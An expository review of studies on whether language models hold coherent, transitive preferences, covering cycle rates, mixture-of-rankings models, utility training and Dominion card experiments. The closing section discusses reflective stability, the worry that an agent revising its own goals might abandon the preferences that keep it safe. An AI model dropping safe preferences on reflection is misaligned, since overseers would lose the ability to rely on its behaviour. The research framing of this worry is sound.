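Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events for *Utility Engineering*, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and combined the results.

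Because 500 events form 124,750 pairs, they compared only some of them, concentrating on pairs that seemed close. They then fitted a model in which each event $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and its own amount of random variation $\sigma_x$. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The event with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so a model that fits this formula has no cycles in its majority choices.

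Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles directly in randomly drawn triples of events. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or placed the questions inside long software logs.

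A low rate of cycles is easier to achieve with such a varied list, since few triples are as hard to rank as three similar answers to one question. A low rate can still mean many cycles, because the 500 events form 20.7 million triples and 1% of those is about 200,000.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) repeated the cycle measurement with 20 models. In comparisons based on questions from Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding models that strongly favoured one position weakened the correlation to −0.60. In comparisons based on GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, the correlation without those models was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

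Whether always answering "A" counts as inconsistency depends partly on how inconsistency is defined. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as expressing indifference when the prompt forbids a tie, and they show that utilities predict choices much better when "always A" counts as an even split. *AI Revealed Preferences* counts any cycle as incoherent, including those the habit produces. The second view seems safer for an agent that must act, because if the agent has this habit, whoever orders the options can decide what it does whenever it is nearly indifferent.

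### Jokes, cities, isotopes and a runaway car

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used options that were more alike and compared every pair. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task several times in both orders under each of four wordings, with the options labelled by random letters.

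The researchers tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Any chooser that gives each option a fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score meets this condition.

GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, clearly failed it. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices form a cycle, so they break weak stochastic transitivity as well.

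With so many triples, some would fail by chance. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues estimated how large the failures would be if each model had only one noisy ranking:

1. They calculated each item's average win rate against the other 49.
2. They fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their averages. The curve could have any shape, as long as it never fell when the gap grew.
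3. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of choices and measured how far these fell short of the strong condition.
4. They compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all combinations of model and task, and in every combination when each wording and order was analysed separately. But the size of the difference varied greatly. The typical excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many comparisons, a test can detect departures too small to matter to any user.

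A bias towards the first option could also cause a failure when the order is held fixed. Suppose a model has one ranking, with scores of 2 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z, and being listed first adds 0.75. If Y always comes first and X always last, the Bradley-Terry formula gives X a 56% chance against Y and Y an 85% chance against Z. It gives X only a 78% chance against Z, below the minimum of 85% that the strong condition requires. Averaging the two orders would remove this failure. The pooled data balance the orders and also failed the test, but they mix four wordings, so averaging the orders within each wording would be a cleaner test.

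### How both findings can hold

A model can have no cycle in its majority choices and still fail the strong condition. Suppose it follows the ranking A, B, C 60% of the time and the ranking B, C, A the other 40%:

| Preference | Under A, B, C (60%) | Under B, C, A (40%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Yes | No | 60% |
| B over C | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| A over C | Yes | No | 60% |

The majority choices rank A above B and B above C. Since B always beats C, the strong condition requires A to always beat C too, but A beats C only 60% of the time. Chawla and colleagues order the items in each triple by their average win rates over the whole task, so their measure would detect this failure if A's average were above B's.

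Accuracy tests can miss the failure. The ranking A, B, C predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs, so it scores 100% even though the model chooses against it 40% of the time in two of those pairs. Mazeika and colleagues measured accuracy this way, converting each set of repeated answers into one preferred option. High accuracy therefore shows that one ranking predicts what a model usually chooses, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the model makes that choice.

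The rate of cycles is more informative if it comes from single answers. Mazeika and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of a cycle in sampled preferences. If this means drawing one answer for each pair, the model in the table would produce a cycle 24% of the time, because it chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C always and C over A 40% of the time. An average below 1% would then mean that such even splits were rare among the largest models' triples. More uneven splits could still be consistent with both studies' results. If the model followed the first ranking 99% of the time, single answers would form a cycle just under 1% of the time, and the model would still choose A over C one percentage point less often than the strong condition requires.

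The studies also used different kinds of noise. Chawla and colleagues rejected single rankings in which every item has the same noise, but *Utility Engineering* uses a formula that gives each event its own noise level. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. A then beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C only 74% of the time. One utility function produces all three rates, yet they break the strong condition because C's utility varies much more than the others. This type of model could explain some of the failures that Chawla and colleagues found, but not the cycle in majority choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

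### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several consistent rankings, which can produce cycles just as a group of consistent annotators can produce a Condorcet cycle. They call this a parliament of thoughts. They suggest it arises because models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from annotators who may also disagree.

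In their mixture model, each comparison begins with a random draw of one set of scores, with fixed chances $\pi_k$. The model then either tosses a fair coin, with probability $\alpha_k$, or follows the Bradley-Terry formula for that set. The chance of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

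where $\theta_{ik}$ is item $i$'s score in set $k$. The coin represents cases in which a language model declines to judge and picks at random. The researchers allowed up to five sets, which they call components, and estimated the chances and scores from the data.

To count the components, they used a measure that gives less weight to rare ones. It is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 2 if two have equal weight. The 60–40 mixture above would score 1.96. The results for the seven models were:

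| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

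An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly, so its number is unreliable.

More components can always fit the same data better, so the researchers also tested the mixture on pairs left out of the fitting. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the mixture to four and predicted the choice rates in the fifth. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as both an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and a version with the added coin toss. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

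Chawla and colleagues say the gains were small for jokes and populations because the models had nearly one component there, but their own counts don't fit this well. OLMo 3 7B has 4.86 components for populations, and Gemma 4 31B has 3.12 for jokes. The gains show that one set of Bradley-Terry scores is often too rigid. But the comparison did not include a single utility function with different noise for each item, or a score with an added cyclic part, and either might predict the choices equally well.

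### Plural values or stable mistakes

The best evidence that components can represent values comes from human answers to the moral dilemmas, which the mixture split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, represents a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, represents a preference for protecting law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single component resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

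The components of other models are harder to interpret. One component for Gemma 3 12B favors saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller, and it is hard to think of a moral view that supports both choices.

The factual tasks are a stronger reason for doubt. Denver has one population, so a model's conflicting rankings of it reflect mistakes rather than values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main component ranks it 41st and two other components rank it third. Triples that include Denver break the strong condition more than twice as often as the average triple. Chawla and colleagues accept that these are mistakes and call them structured confusion. But if plural values were the main reason models need several components, jokes should need more components than facts. Across the seven models, the average is 2.0 for jokes, 2.3 for populations and 2.4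 for half-lives.

A count of one component is also ambiguous, because it can reflect firm values, good knowledge or ignorance. For half-lives, the researchers suggest that models with partial knowledge switch between several wrong rankings, while models with no knowledge may settle on a single uninformative one.

A mixture of rankings does not always explain the failures it was meant to explain. Gemma 4 31B has only one component for moral dilemmas, yet its choices fell short of the strong condition by about 3 points more than the simulations allowed. OLMo 3 7B has only one component for half-lives, and its excess was almost 8 points. Something other than switching between rankings must cause these failures, perhaps uneven noise or a bias towards one position.

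High counts are less reliable because, in tests with artificial data, the method recovered one, two or three components well but was less accurate with five, especially for the rarer ones. It also performed poorly when there were many similar rankings or when most choices were coin tosses. The value of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, close to the maximum of five that the researchers allowed, is good evidence that one ranking fits the model's choices poorly, but weak evidence that the model has five moral outlooks. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several components, and that nobody has checked the components against the models' reasoning or internal activity.

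### From repeated answers to a single action

Researchers can ask a model the same question many times, but an agent usually acts on one answer. The 60–40 model could choose among the three options in at least three ways. It could follow whichever ranking it draws, which gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. It could follow the majority in each pair, which always gives A. Or it could pick the option with the highest Bradley-Terry score fitted to the three pairs, which always gives B because B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%.

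The best policy depends on what the rankings represent. If they are two mistaken beliefs about city sizes, the agent should look up the answer. If they are two defensible moral views, a random draw decides which one a user gets, so asking the user may be better. A model with a single component is more predictable but can leave out some human views. On moral dilemmas, for example, Gemma 4 31B consistently follows something like the largest human component and never the view behind the 26%.

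How often the agent switches rankings also matters. Suppose the 60–40 model owns A and receives the three offers of the standard money pump: C for A, B for C, and A for B plus a cent. If it draws a new ranking for each offer, and a cent never changes its choice, it accepts all three 24% of the time. If it keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, it never accepts all three, because it refuses the first trade under the ranking A, B, C and the last under B, C, A. The models in the experiment answered each comparison in a separate prompt, so the experiment did not measure how long a ranking lasts. An agent that can see its earlier choices might be much more consistent than these results suggest.

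A utility function may fit well and still predict a model's actions poorly. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities failed to predict almost 40% of the decisions.

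*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. For each of seven models, it fitted one ranking to the model's choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and the choices passed checks for transitivity. In behavioural experiments, however, the preferences did not work as incentives. An agent that answers questions about its preferences consistently therefore won't necessarily work towards what it says it prefers.

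### Tversky's gambles for language models

If a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the rates at which it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 200%, as with consistent annotators. Researchers can test this without estimating the rankings. In the 60–40 example, the rates add up to exactly 200%, so the example just passes the test. It also satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

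Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, applied both tests to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used five sets of gambles from experiments on people, three of them from Tversky. Each set has five gambles, which form 20 ordered pairs. The models made 60,000 choices in total, using ten random seeds and six ways of writing the chances and prizes.

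For each language model, set and format, the researchers compared how well the data supported each transitive model against one that allows any choice rates. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten of these were against the mixture of rankings and one was against weak stochastic transitivity. Of the 11, seven came from one language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from the format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

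All 11 failures came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to answer users, and none came from the base models. Song and colleagues suggest that this further training may have caused the failures. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because most of the failures came from one small model. The models are also several generations old.

Passing these tests does not show that a model has useful preferences. A model that chooses at random picks each gamble 50% of the time, which satisfies both conditions. A model that always picks the first gamble gets the same rates, because the researchers combined the two orders in which each pair appeared. Before delegating decisions to a model, an owner would also need to check that it prefers better gambles to worse ones. Song and colleagues doubt that developers should enforce transitivity everywhere. With five options, only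 about 12% of all possible sets of choice rates satisfy the weak condition and 5% fit a mixture of rankings, so enforcing either one could make a system inflexible.

### Training on a utility function

A developer who wants consistent choices could try to train a utility function into the model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, first measured the preferences that twelve models already had. The models chose between investments described by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. When a model chose A over B and B over C, it also chose A over C 86% to 100% of the time. The models also always preferred an investment with a higher expected return and less risk.

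The models violated other requirements of a stable utility function much more often. When the two investments were identical, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of their probability, on average, on one label. Adding a third investment that was worse than both others changed the odds between those two. On a scale where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds change by a factor of three, the models averaged between 0.12 and 0.92. An agent can have almost no cycles and still respond to irrelevant features of a menu. These features are most likely to affect its decision when two options are close in value.

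Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ sets how much the model dislikes risk. Consider one investment with a return of 18 and a standard deviation of 55, and another with 5 and 10. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, the risky one is worth 17.7 and the safe one 5.0. With $\beta$ at 0.0045, their values are 2.9 and 4.4, so the safe one wins. Training moved the model's log-odds towards a multiple of the difference in value. On new menus, the estimated $\beta$ was 0.000087 for the first target and 0.00456 for the second.

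The training method can also penalise cycles directly. For three investments, it calculates

$$g_{AB} + g_{BC} - g_{AC}$$

where $g_{AB}$ is the model's log-odds of choosing A over B. This is the sum of log-odds around the cycle, which is zero whenever one set of scores fits the choices. The model pays a penalty for any other sum. A further penalty applies if any of the three choices goes against the target utility or agrees with it only narrowly. This second part is necessary because a ranking that is the exact reverse of the owner's also has a sum of zero.

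The results don't show whether the cycle penalty works. For the more cautious target, a simpler training method produced consistent choices in 99.9% of chains. With the fuller method, the figure fell to 95.8%, with 5 of 120 chains forming cycles. But the penalty may never have been active, because the training data that Buchanan and Foster list for this run include no triples, and their method leaves out any penalty that has no examples. The fuller method did reduce the effect of adding an inferior third option, raising the score on that measure from 0.59 to 0.80.

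If the penalty works, it would give an agent a consistent default for quick choices between investments. Buchanan and Foster measured a single word of output, produced before the model could reason, and they leave open whether the preference persists after longer deliberation or extends to other kinds of decision.

### Asking models to remove their own cycles

A model might also repair its preferences when someone points out a cycle. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, using Dominion, a game in which players compete by adding cards to their decks. They described a position in the game and asked the model which of two cards it would rather have, for every pair in a set of six. They then listed the cycles in its answers, showed it one and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove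 the cycle. They repeated this with 50 sets of cards and six phrasings of the question. Half of the phrasings asked whether to keep the cycle, so that a habit of answering yes would not decide the result.

GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and chose to remove them every time, under all six phrasings, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them. Both models almost always preferred a card to a strictly worse one, so Lucassen and colleagues do not think the cycles arose because the models misunderstood the game.

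They were interested in reflective stability. A property of an AI system is reflectively stable if the system would preserve it when given the chance to change itself. They argue that agents will re-examine their goals more often as the agents get better at revising plans. This could make an agent unsafe if it behaves well only because of preferences that it would abandon on inspection. The results are consistent with that worry, but also with a model that becomes more stable and remains willing to follow instructions.

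Dominion is a favourable case for repairing cyclic preferences, because a card is useful only for winning. A cycle therefore probably contains a misjudgement, which a good player would want to correct. Fred's choice of lunch has no such external goal, so a model might reasonably answer differently there. The two models are also old by 2026 standards, and comparing two models cannot establish a trend.

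Agreeing to remove a cycle is also easier than removing it, because the agent still has to decide which preference to reverse before it can act. The experiment included no request for a new ranking and no check on whether the models' later choices changed.
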